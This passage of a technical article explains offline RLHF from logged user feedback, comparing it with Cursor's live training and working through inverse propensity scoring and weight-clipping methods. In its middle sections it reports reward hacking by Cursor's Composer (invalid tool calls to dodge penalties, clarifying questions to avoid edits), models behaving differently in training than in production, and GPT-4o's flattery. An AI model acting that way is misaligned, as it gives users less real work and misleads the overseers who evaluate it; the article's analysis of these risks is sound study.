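# Offline reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning from logged ratings, and how it can reinforce bad answers

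## Background: training a model on a log of rated outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of model outputs. It suits tasks such as translation, summarisation and chat, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can usually tell whether an answer is good. In the offline variant, the judgements exist before training starts. The operator of a deployed model has stored its answers to requests along with people's reactions, and a new model learns from this log without showing anyone its own answers during training.

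### Policy, reward and policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A reward is a number that measures how good the action turned out to be, and training changes the policy to raise its average reward. In textbook problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the policy takes a long chain of actions, and each one changes the situation for the next. The setup for language models is usually simpler, and standard practice treats the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action, with one reward at the end (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

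Let x stand for the input, y for the output, δ for the reward (here a number between 0 and 1), and π(y|x) for the probability that the policy π gives to y when the input is x. A language model does not hold a ready-made probability for every text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole output is the product of these steps:

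π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

These products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. If a model gives each of 100 successive tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00003.

The usual way to raise the average reward is the policy gradient. The model produces outputs at random, according to its own probabilities. Each output then earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that high-reward outputs become more probable. Write J(π) for the average reward and ∇ for the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. Then

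∇J(π) = E[ δ(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π,

where E is the average over inputs and outputs. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example from a code editor that suggests edits as the programmer types. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, even though nobody programmed that threshold in.

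The condition "y drawn from π" means that the average runs over outputs of the current model. After one update, the outputs already collected came from the previous, slightly different model, so strictly speaking the formula no longer applies to them. Jackson and colleagues avoid this problem by deploying each updated model and collecting new reactions. A developer who has only stored data cannot do that, and has to learn about one model from the outputs of another.

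### What a log contains

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) represents a log as a set of triples, each containing an input x, the output y that the user saw, and a reward δ. The deployed model that produced the outputs is the logging policy, μ. The new model that a developer wants to train or evaluate is the target policy, π. If the deployed model chooses at random among several outputs, the operator can also store the propensity μ(y|x), the probability with which the logging policy chose the output it showed.

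The reward can be an explicit rating, or a developer can infer it from behaviour, such as whether the user copied a translation unchanged. Logs of present-day assistants often contain no numerical reward. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from triples of a user's task, the logged response and the user's next message, which may or may not contain feedback on that response. Anyone who wants a value for δ has to extract it from that message.

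Feedback of any form concerns only the output that the person saw. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines finds out what the chosen machine pays and learns nothing about the rest. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, the developer has a correct answer for each input and a formula for measuring distance from it, and so can score any output. From a rating of 0.1 for one translation, the developer learns that it was poor, but not which translation would have been better. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, identify two defects in such data. The log is biased, because outputs that the old system favoured appear too often, and it is incomplete, because feedback on every other output is missing. Adding more users fixes neither defect if the same system still chooses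 what they see.

The technique predates present-day chatbots. Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983 for observational studies of cause and effect, in which the researcher does not decide who receives a treatment. Reinforcement-learning researchers worked on a related problem called off-policy learning, which means evaluating or improving one policy with data that another policy generated. Advertising, web search and news recommendation then supplied the logs, since those systems record clicks with almost no effort. Swaminathan and Joachims extended the approach to outputs with many parts, and Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler applied it to machine translation in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017). That same year, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler pointed out in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that free translation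 services were gathering user feedback that nobody in the field had yet used. RLHF under its present name has largely separate origins. Lambert traces it from TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions, through 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on comparisons of play in Atari games, to language models from 2019 and then ChatGPT.

### How many outputs there are

Missing feedback is a much larger problem for a system that generates text than for one that picks from a stock of advertisements. Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000^100 possible outputs of 100 tokens, or about 5 × 10^447. Vocabularies have grown since then. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) puts Google's Gemma 4 at about 262,000.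 With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^530 possible outputs of the same length.

These figures overstate the practical difficulty, since nearly all of the combinations are gibberish and a trained model gives them almost no probability. The number of sensible outputs is still large. If a 100-token answer has 20 places where either of two words would work, it has more than a million acceptable versions, even without changes to its structure or content. By contrast, Kreutzer and colleagues note that semantic parsing, which turns a question into a formal query such as a database command, may have only one correct output for each question. A log may then contain many wrong queries for a question but not the right one.

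Almost every input in the log appears with a single output. A person using a chatbot or a translation service sees one output and reacts to it, and will not rate dozens of alternatives. The log could contain a second output for an input only if someone submitted the same input again. Exact repeats are rare, apart from greetings and stock phrases, because inputs are long texts and, in a chat, include the conversation so far. Even when an input does repeat, a service that always shows its most probable output will return the same text.

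### Three settings behind the words "online" and "offline"

Both the outputs a model learns from and the human feedback can be either fixed before training or collected during it. People who write about RLHF often say "offline" or "online" without specifying whether they mean the outputs or the feedback. Distinguishing three settings helps avoid this ambiguity.

| Setting | Source of the outputs | Source of the rewards | Example |
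|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline training | Stored before training begins | Stored human feedback on those outputs | Training on a log; DPO on a fixed set of pairs |
| Fresh sampling with a learned reward | The model in training | A reward model fitted to stored human feedback | Ordinary RLHF |
| Live training | Updated models, deployed to users | New reactions from those users | Cursor Tab |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines training as fully offline when the data is collected once and stays fixed during training, and the new policy acts in the world only after training has finished. Levine and colleagues distinguish this from off-policy learning in the broader sense, where an algorithm reuses old data but each updated policy keeps adding more. An algorithm that works well when some of its data is old can still fail when all of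 it is.

Ordinary RLHF has three steps in Lambert's account. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for any output, including ones no person has judged. Finally, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method updates the language model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Because people judge outputs only in the second step, generating more outputs in the third, even millions, will not correct a reward model that is wrong about some kind of answer.

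Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on stored pairs of outputs, without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the output that people preferred relative to the one they rejected. DPO is usually fully offline, but it learns from pairs rather than single rated outputs.

DPO can also train on fresh outputs, which can make the terms "online" and "offline" confusing. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the copy of the model that writes the responses received the latest parameters. They call training "online" when this happens after every update, "offline" when it happens only once, before training begins, and "semi-online" in between. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses in all three conditions. So their online training uses freshly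 sampled responses but no live users.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, applies the same two terms to the human data. Offline learning uses a fixed log of comparisons that the fitted model does not influence, while in online learning each round's updated policy generates responses for new feedback. RLHF with a reward model fitted once is therefore offline in Kang's sense and online in the sense of Lanchantin and colleagues. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the field has no unified definition of these terms. It classes RLHF as online because it treats the reward model's score as a signal from the environment, but reports that other researchers reject this because a frozen reward model cannot consistently stand in for the environment. Kang's usage is more informative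 for anyone asking how much a body of human feedback can support, because the amount of human evidence stays the same however much text the model generates.

The meaning of "on-policy" has loosened in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, the term describes data from the exact current version of the policy. Lambert notes that in work on preference training, it can also cover outputs from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

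Live training is the least common of the three. The Cursor Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. They write that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers. The same company now also applies the method to its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing for regressions. Operators who avoid live training do so largely because a bad update, or the effects of hostile feedback, would reach real users. In an intermediate arrangement, paid annotators judge the outputs of each new version before any customer sees them, which supplies fresh human data without experimenting on the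 public.

### A log with two rows

A small invented log is enough to work through the calculations by hand. Suppose a deployed model receives two inputs, x1 and x2. It answers x1 with y1, which the user rates 0.9, and x2 with y2, which the user rates 0.1. The logging policy gave y1 a probability of 0.5 and y2 a probability of 0.1. x2 has two other possible answers, z and w, which the model never showed to anyone.

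| Input | Output | Reward | Propensity | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | y1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| x2 | y2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| x2 | z | 0.8 (true value, never observed) | Not recorded | No |
| x2 | w | 0 (true value, never observed) | Not recorded | No |

The propensities are far larger than those of real 100-token texts, which keeps the arithmetic short. We know the rewards of z and w only because the example is invented. A developer with a real log would have only the first two rows. From those, the developer could tell that y2 was a poor answer to x2, but would have no reason to prefer z, which the user would have liked, to w, which is worthless.

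## Why train on a log instead of on live users

If the owner of the two-row log trained on live users instead, they would soon learn that z is better than w. The deployed model would sometimes answer x2 with z and sometimes with w, users would react, and after enough repeats the model would favour z. In the meantime, some users would get the worthless answer w, and every reaction, honest or not, would change the model for later users. Kreutzer and colleagues consider this too risky, so they store users' judgements and train offline. Cursor, the company behind the Tab model, does train on live users.

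### Testing an update before release

A developer who trains on a log can finish a new model, test it for as long as needed, and discard it if it fails, before any user sees its answers. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason for training its chatbot offline.

The argument assumes that tests find the faults that matter, but rare faults are hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, the developer needs about 300,000 test answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Other faults are common but hard to recognise. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in the company's evaluations, but OpenAI withdrew it days after release because it flattered users. Models may also behave differently in tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico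 Cassano of Cursor says that a coding model can sometimes detect whether its environment is real or simulated, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Training on a log lets a developer test each version without a deadline. With stored data, the developer can pay experts to probe a model for a month before releasing it. An operator who trains on live users can also test each version before release, but one who wants a new version every few hours has to rely mostly on automatic tests.

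### Hostile and unrepresentative feedback

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning, and Tay's website promised that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (International Business Times, 2016) reported that trolls got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs within 24 hours. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

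Kreutzer and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as an illustration of what can go wrong with learning from live users. Tay is not ideal evidence about training, because a chatbot can post offensive text either after a bad update to its parameters or simply by imitating messages it has just received, and offline training protects only against the bad update. Still, a log lets the operator review messages before training on them, which is impossible when a bot learns in real time. For example, Jaques and colleagues collected 46,061 pairs of user input and chatbot response, then removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs, which left 45,179 pairs for training.

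Filters like this one catch records that look bad individually. They would miss a few hundred users who agree to give top ratings to every answer that praises a particular company, because each record looks like ordinary satisfaction. Detecting the campaign requires comparing users with each other over time, which is easier with six months of records than with two hours' worth. Filtering also cannot correct a sample that leaves people out. If only enthusiasts rate answers, deleting some of their ratings will not reveal what everyone else thought.

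### Whether users get worse answers

Policy-gradient training compares outputs that earned high rewards with outputs that earned low ones, so the model needs some randomness to produce different outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues note that production systems nevertheless show users only the most likely output, to spare them inferior ones.

This assumes that the model's favourite is a good answer. That is true for x1 in the small log, where y1 scored 0.9 and most experiments would have done worse. But for x2, the favourite, y2, is a bad answer, and picking at random among y2, z and w would score 0.3 on average, three times as much as showing y2 every time. So a rule against experiments protects users when the model already favours a good answer, but it also means they keep getting bad answers when it doesn't.

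Training on a log does not always spare users from inferior outputs, because users see them during collection if the operator varies the outputs. Not varying the outputs avoids this but makes the log less informative.

### Auditing a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset lets the developer look for the cause of a fault in a new model by removing a suspicious batch of records, retraining, and checking whether the fault disappears. The developer can also compare two training algorithms on identical data.

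The effects of bad ratings are much harder to undo in live training, because each version of the model determines what data comes next. Suppose hostile ratings in the first week make a model ruder. The operator can delete those ratings later, but the second week's data still consists of reactions to the ruder model, and nobody knows how people would have reacted to the original one.

Auditing a log requires people to examine the data, but there can now be too much for them to read in full. Cursor reports that training for Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI division, included trillions of tokens of data on how users interact with codebases and software tools. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 5,000 years to read one trillion tokens. In practice, auditors rely on samples, searches and automatic classifiers, and anything these miss goes into training.

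### Feedback loops between the model and its users

People can react only to what a model shows them, so each version of a model influences the feedback that trains the next. Take two answers to the same request, A and B, which the model gives equally often. Users approve of A 60% of the time and of B 40% of the time. Suppose the operator trains each new version to reproduce the approved answers in the proportions in which they occur. If p is A's current share, its share in the next version is

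0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)).

After one round A's share is 60%. After two it is 69%, because A now has both a higher approval rate and more appearances. The odds in favour of A grow by half each round, and after ten rounds the model gives A 98% of the time. Ten rounds take about two days at five hours a round, or two and a half years with a new model every three months. Offline training therefore slows the loop but doesn't remove it if each model's log trains its successor.

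Data from outside the loop limits the drift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses repeated training on a mixture of high-quality real data and text from earlier versions of the model, and concludes that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training. Likewise, in the example with A and B, A's share levels off at about 87% if 10% of every training set comes from a fixed source in which the two answers are equally common. An operator can mix in such data whether training is live or offline.

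Training on a log helps less if the model also changes what people want. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) concerns a loop in which language models learn from human preferences while their outputs influence those preferences. Giving everyone a personal model would not solve this, since each person would then be in a small echo chamber of their own. A developer who retrains once a year on a log is still using opinions that last year's model may have helped to form, though the slower pace gives people more time to notice the influence.

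Fast training loops can also multiply mistakes in interpreting feedback. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small language-model agents in a simulated online shop and fine-tuned each agent every night on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted. When the shop's true score served as the judge, test scores rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When a separate model instead inferred success from what the simulated customers wrote, three of the five agents almost stopped buying anything after the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3. Each of the three had been trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with the customer politely thanking the agent for trying.

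These models were very small (600 million parameters), and the experiment had no rule for blocking a bad update. Kongsilp tested the agents every morning, so the collapse showed up in the scores almost at once, but each agent kept using the damaged version. An operator who checked the scores before release could have blocked that version. In offline training, the same misreading would have damaged one candidate model, which the developer could have rejected.

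### How Cursor trains on live users

If the reward is *a* for an accepted suggestion and −*b* for a rejected one, a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). Tab's values of 0.75 and −0.25 give the 25% threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

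Cursor could have taken the more cautious approach of filtering out bad suggestions. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, its rival GitHub Copilot used a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid it if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used live reactions to change the Tab model itself. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

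Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage than Tab, because it edits files and runs commands. Each update draws on billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version, and Cursor releases the result only if a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, shows no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues measured the effect on Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time:

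| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. They also do not show that live training was needed, because there was no comparison with a model trained offline on the same interactions.

Cursor argues that older data would work less well. Its reward signal is noisy even when the data comes from the current model, and Jackson and colleagues expect that training on another model's data (off-policy training) would make over-optimisation more likely, meaning that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps. They report no measurements of this. For example, suppose a log comes from a model that writes long explanations, and users preferred the shorter ones. Training on that log pushes the new model toward shorter explanations. Once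 they are shorter than any in the log, developers can't tell from the log that they have become too short, whereas live users would complain the same day.

### Two reward hacks

Live training gave Composer opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases.

In one case, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, which is an instruction to read a file or run a command. Real attempts at difficult tasks often failed and received negative rewards, while invalid calls received none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

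In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, but this reward function kept favoring fewer edits, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

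Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but they think it is more likely to be caught there. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Their objections alert developers to each attempted hack.

This argument is only partly convincing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of these cases the reward did not. Someone who receives a polite question may not realise that the model is avoiding work. Flattery would be even harder to catch this way, because the users it works on would not complain.

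Reward hacking can also occur when training doesn't involve users. Cursor encountered it again when training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, such as rebuilding a deleted feature so that the software passes its tests. Fully offline training prevents a model from trying a new trick and being rewarded for it, but the model can still copy tricks already in the log.

### Other systems in 2026

Few other companies have described anything like Cursor's live training, but research groups have proposed the idea for other kinds of agent. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that trains a personal agent on users' corrections, repeated queries and explicit feedback while they use it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a cycle in which a company deploys a model, collects its experience, retrains it and deploys it again. The cycle is meant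 for cases where the company cannot access its users' environments and receives feedback only as text.

The evidence for Grok is weaker. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports Elon Musk's announcement in February that the model would improve every week based on usage and feedback. That could mean live training, or that staff read the feedback and adjust the product.

The closest log-based counterpart to Tab is a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the code that developers ended up with after each suggestion and trained the model to produce that code. Before training, they filtered out faulty syntax, passwords and other credentials, malicious patterns and personal information. Most of their experiments used 50,000 examples, which is small for a product with over 10,000 daily users who each make about 273 requests a day.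 Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent Cloud's own developers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among external users.

So a completion model can improve a great deal without live updates. But the Echo log contains far more than bandit feedback, because it includes the developer's own solution, whereas Tab's reward records only acceptance or rejection. Dong and colleagues also used live A/B tests to choose the mix of training data, so they did experiment on users, though without automatic updates.

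### When a log is necessary

Cursor's experience shows that the risk of live training is sometimes acceptable, but its products are unusually well suited to it. A bad Tab suggestion only briefly distracts a programmer, whose reaction arrives immediately. Even so, at 400 million requests a day, each version handles 25 to 33 million requests before the next one is ready. A faulty medical chatbot could do serious harm over that many answers.

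Fast rollback helps only if the operator discovers the fault in time. If bad medical advice takes three weeks to show its effects, an operator that releases a new version every five hours will have released about 100 more by then, each trained partly on reactions from people who did not yet know the advice was bad. Restoring an old version would not help the patients who had already followed the advice. Cursor already has a mild form of this problem. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, and are adapting their training to this.

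The case for offline training seems strong for systems whose mistakes are serious or slow to appear. The developer can also release the finished model to 1% of users first, which provides live evidence while limiting how many people a fault can affect. Where mistakes do little harm and are quickly visible, avoiding live updates is more a matter of preference. Developers of any system can benefit from inspecting the data before training and repeating the training on identical data, but the developer of an autocomplete tool may reasonably decide that these benefits aren't worth the delay.

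Feedback that was wrong when users gave it is just as misleading after six months in a log. Kongsilp also tested agents in simulated customer service, where customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had actually changed their booking or order. The judge mostly read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which customers had thanked the agent.

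## Estimating what a different model would have earned

A developer who has trained a candidate model offline will want to know whether users would like it better than the deployed one. The log contains people's reactions only to the deployed model's answers. So the question is counterfactual: what average reward would the target policy π have earned if it had answered the same requests in place of the logging policy μ? This quantity is the value of π:

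V(π) = E[ δ(x, y) ], with x drawn from users' requests and y drawn from π.

### Why the average rating is the wrong number

Suppose users send the same request 1,000 times. The deployed model gives a short answer 800 times and a long answer 200 times. Every short answer earns 0.4 and every long one earns 0.9, so the average logged reward is 0.5. The candidate model would give the long answer 70% of the time, so it would earn an average of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75. The logged average doesn't depend on the candidate, because it estimates V(μ), the value of the deployed model.

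The log does contain ratings of both answers, but in the wrong proportions. The developer can correct this by counting each short answer as 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of a record and each long answer as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 records:

(800 × 0.375 × 0.4 + 200 × 3.5 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.75.

### Inverse propensity scoring and its proof

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applies this correction to any log. Each record gets an importance weight w(x, y) = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), and the estimate is the average weighted reward over the n records:

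V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) δᵢ.

To see why this works, fix an input x and write r(x, y) for the average reward that people give to output y. The value of π on this input is a sum over all possible outputs:

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

= Σ μ(y|x) × [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] × r(x, y)

= E[ w(x, y) r(x, y) ], with y drawn from μ.

The second line multiplies and divides each term by μ(y|x). The third line holds because a sum weighted by μ's probabilities is an average over outputs drawn from μ, as the logged outputs were. Averaging over inputs then gives V(π). Each record's weighted reward therefore has expected value V(π), and so does the mean of n records. This means IPS is unbiased, so its errors would average to zero over many hypothetical logs. The proof doesn't require a model of what people like, but it relies on three conditions.

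**Support.** Dividing by μ(y|x) works only if the old model had some chance of showing every output the new one might produce. The estimate leaves out any reward from outputs the old model could never have shown, which is a serious problem for services that always show the most probable output.

**Known propensities.** If the recorded propensity is half the true one, the record counts twice as much as it should. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, report that propensities are often unavailable in advertising systems like Meta's, where an ad passes through several stages before anyone sees it. The operator of a language model can run stored answers back through the model to get their probabilities, but these can be wrong too. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared Llama 3.3 70B with an identical copy of itself. The weights should all have been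 1, but they varied widely. Landesberg and Narayan suspect mismatched tokenisation and random variation in the service that ran the model.

The proof uses the same r(x, y) for both policies, so people's average rating of an answer must not depend on which model they used. Letting users choose their model can break this condition. Suppose half of the users prefer concise summaries and half prefer detailed ones, and they rate their preferred style 0.9 and the other 0.2. If everyone picks the model that suits them, both models average 0.9 in the log. If the operator then moved everyone to the concise model, its average would fall to 0.55.

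*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small experiment can solve this problem. The operator randomly assigns models to some users, learns from their ratings how people judge each kind of output, and runs every model on stored inputs to see what it would have written. The large log then only reduces estimation error. However, the proof covers only single exchanges. In longer conversations, users' traits affect what they write next, and therefore what the model writes next.

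### Why long texts are hard

An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a particular log. A text's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 1.1 times as high as the old model did, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

Setting every reward to 1 in the proof shows that the weights average 1 over the old model's outputs. A weight of 13,800 can therefore occur at most once in 13,800 records on average. Most logs of 1,000 records will contain no text with such a weight, and their estimates will tend to be too low. If a log does contain one, a rating of 0.9 for it adds 12.4 to the estimated average reward, even though the true average cannot exceed 1.

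*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the text. For example, if the token ratios have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared weight for a text of T tokens is 1.01^T. This is about 2.7 for 100 tokens and 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

Effective sample size measures how much information survives such uneven weighting:

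ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if a single record dominates. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of ESS records if the weights are only weakly correlated with the values averaged. In the example with short and long answers, the 1,000 ratings have an ESS of 390. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, a million ratings of 1,000-token texts would have an ESS of about 48.

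Landesberg and Narayan found equally discouraging results with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Changing only the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) reduced the ESS to 0.6%, or about 30 responses. Switching to the larger Llama 3.1 405B reduced it to 0.7%. Even the identical copy reached only 26%, because of the faulty probabilities.

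The same problem affects sequences of decisions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.1 for an unmodified language model on 500 patient records, despite a cap on the ratio at each step.

### Evaluating one model and searching for the best

A noisy estimator is less reliable for choosing the best of many models than for evaluating a single one, because the search tends to pick models whose estimates are too high by chance. If 1,000 models would all earn 0.5, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.66, even though the model chosen is no better than the rest.

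The errors also differ in size between policies. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that IPS estimates vary little for a policy close to the logging policy, but widely for one that prefers rarely shown outputs. A policy whose estimate varies widely is more likely to get the highest estimate by chance. Training searches through far more than 1,000 policies, and it can also raise the estimate by making every logged output more probable, whether good or bad.

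### Clipping and counterfactual risk minimisation

The simplest way to limit the damage from huge weights is to clip them, replacing w with a chosen maximum M whenever w exceeds M. But clipping biases the estimate. With M = 2, the long answers in the example get a weight of 2 instead of 3.5, and the candidate's estimated value drops from 0.75 to 0.48. The developer would wrongly conclude that the candidate is slightly worse than the deployed model. Clipping also raises the ESS from 390 to 537, which makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

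Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M near the ratio of the largest propensity to the smallest. In the example, that ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which would leave both weights unchanged. The rule gives no useful limit for texts, because the ratio can be too large. A 100-token text with a probability of 0.9 per token is about 3 × 10^25 times as probable as one of the same length with 0.5 per token.

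Clipping works better when the policy chooses among a few options. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the policies choose a tool and a conversational style, and the weights don't depend on the language model's wording. Clipping the weights at 50 changed at most 0.29% of them, although the weights relied on propensities estimated by a classifier.

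Counterfactual risk minimisation, the training principle that Swaminathan and Joachims propose, adds a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of rewards, it chooses the policy that maximises

V̂_M(π) − c × √(Var/n),

where V̂_M is the clipped estimate, Var is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.02, and another has 0.70 with a standard error of 0.15. With c = 1, their scores are 0.58 and 0.55, so the first wins. Swaminathan and Joachims derive the penalty from a bound on how much worse a policy's true performance can be than its estimate. Their method improved results on multi-label classification, such as assigning several topics to a news article.

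Selecting policies this way is cautious, so a much better policy that rarely overlaps with the log will be passed over. If c is too large, the principle even favours a policy that gives no probability to any logged output, because that policy's estimate and variance are both zero, and a score of zero beats any positive estimate with a penalty larger than itself.

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the ordinary average with

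(1/λ) × log[ (1/n) × Σ exp(λ wᵢ δᵢ) ], with λ below zero.

A huge weighted reward makes its exponential term almost zero, so no single record can dominate the result. The estimate approaches ordinary IPS as λ approaches zero. In the example, λ = −0.1 gives 0.68, which is still too low but much closer to the truth than clipping at 2. In a simulation with extreme rewards, the estimator had a variance of 0.29 and a bias of 0.62, compared with 134 and 0.05 for clipped IPS. The lower variance outweighed the added bias, reducing the mean squared error from 134 to 0.67.

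The new estimator had a less clear advantage when used for training. Behnamnia and colleagues turned a set of handwritten characters into a log by recording only whether the logging policy's guess was right. With correct propensities and a strong logging policy, an older estimator did slightly better (89.2% accuracy against 88.5%). When the propensities were very noisy, all seven methods produced a classifier worse than the logging policy, which scored 88.1%. The new estimator came closest, at 86.1%.

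### Taming the weights of whole texts

Training methods for language models often change the weights more drastically. The table shows how several of them weight a text whose tokens all have a ratio of 1.1.

| Treatment | Weight for 100 tokens | Weight for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,800 | 2.5 × 10^41 |
| Clipping at 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Adding up token deviations | 11 | 101 |
| Length normalisation | 1.1 | 1.1 |
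| VESPO | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Token-level ratios weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product for the whole text. They rely on adding up the ratios' deviations from 1, which *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows is justified when every deviation is tiny. If the ratio for token t is 1 + εₜ, the product of the ratios is then approximately 1 + Σ εₜ. With ε = 0.0001 for each of 100 tokens, the sum and the product both come to about 1.01. With ε = 0.1, the sum gives 11, but the product is about 13,800. Token-level ratios therefore suit a model that is a few updates away from the one that wrote the text, but a log may come from a different model altogether.

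Length normalisation takes the T-th root of the weight, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. A long text then gets the same weight as a short one with the same ratio per token, even though their true weights may be vastly different. When Shen and colleagues added this normalisation to their own method, long answers dominated the updates, the model wrote longer and longer answers, and training collapsed after about 350 steps.

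VESPO, the method of Shen and colleagues, keeps the weight W of the whole text but replaces it with

W^a × exp(b(1 − W)).

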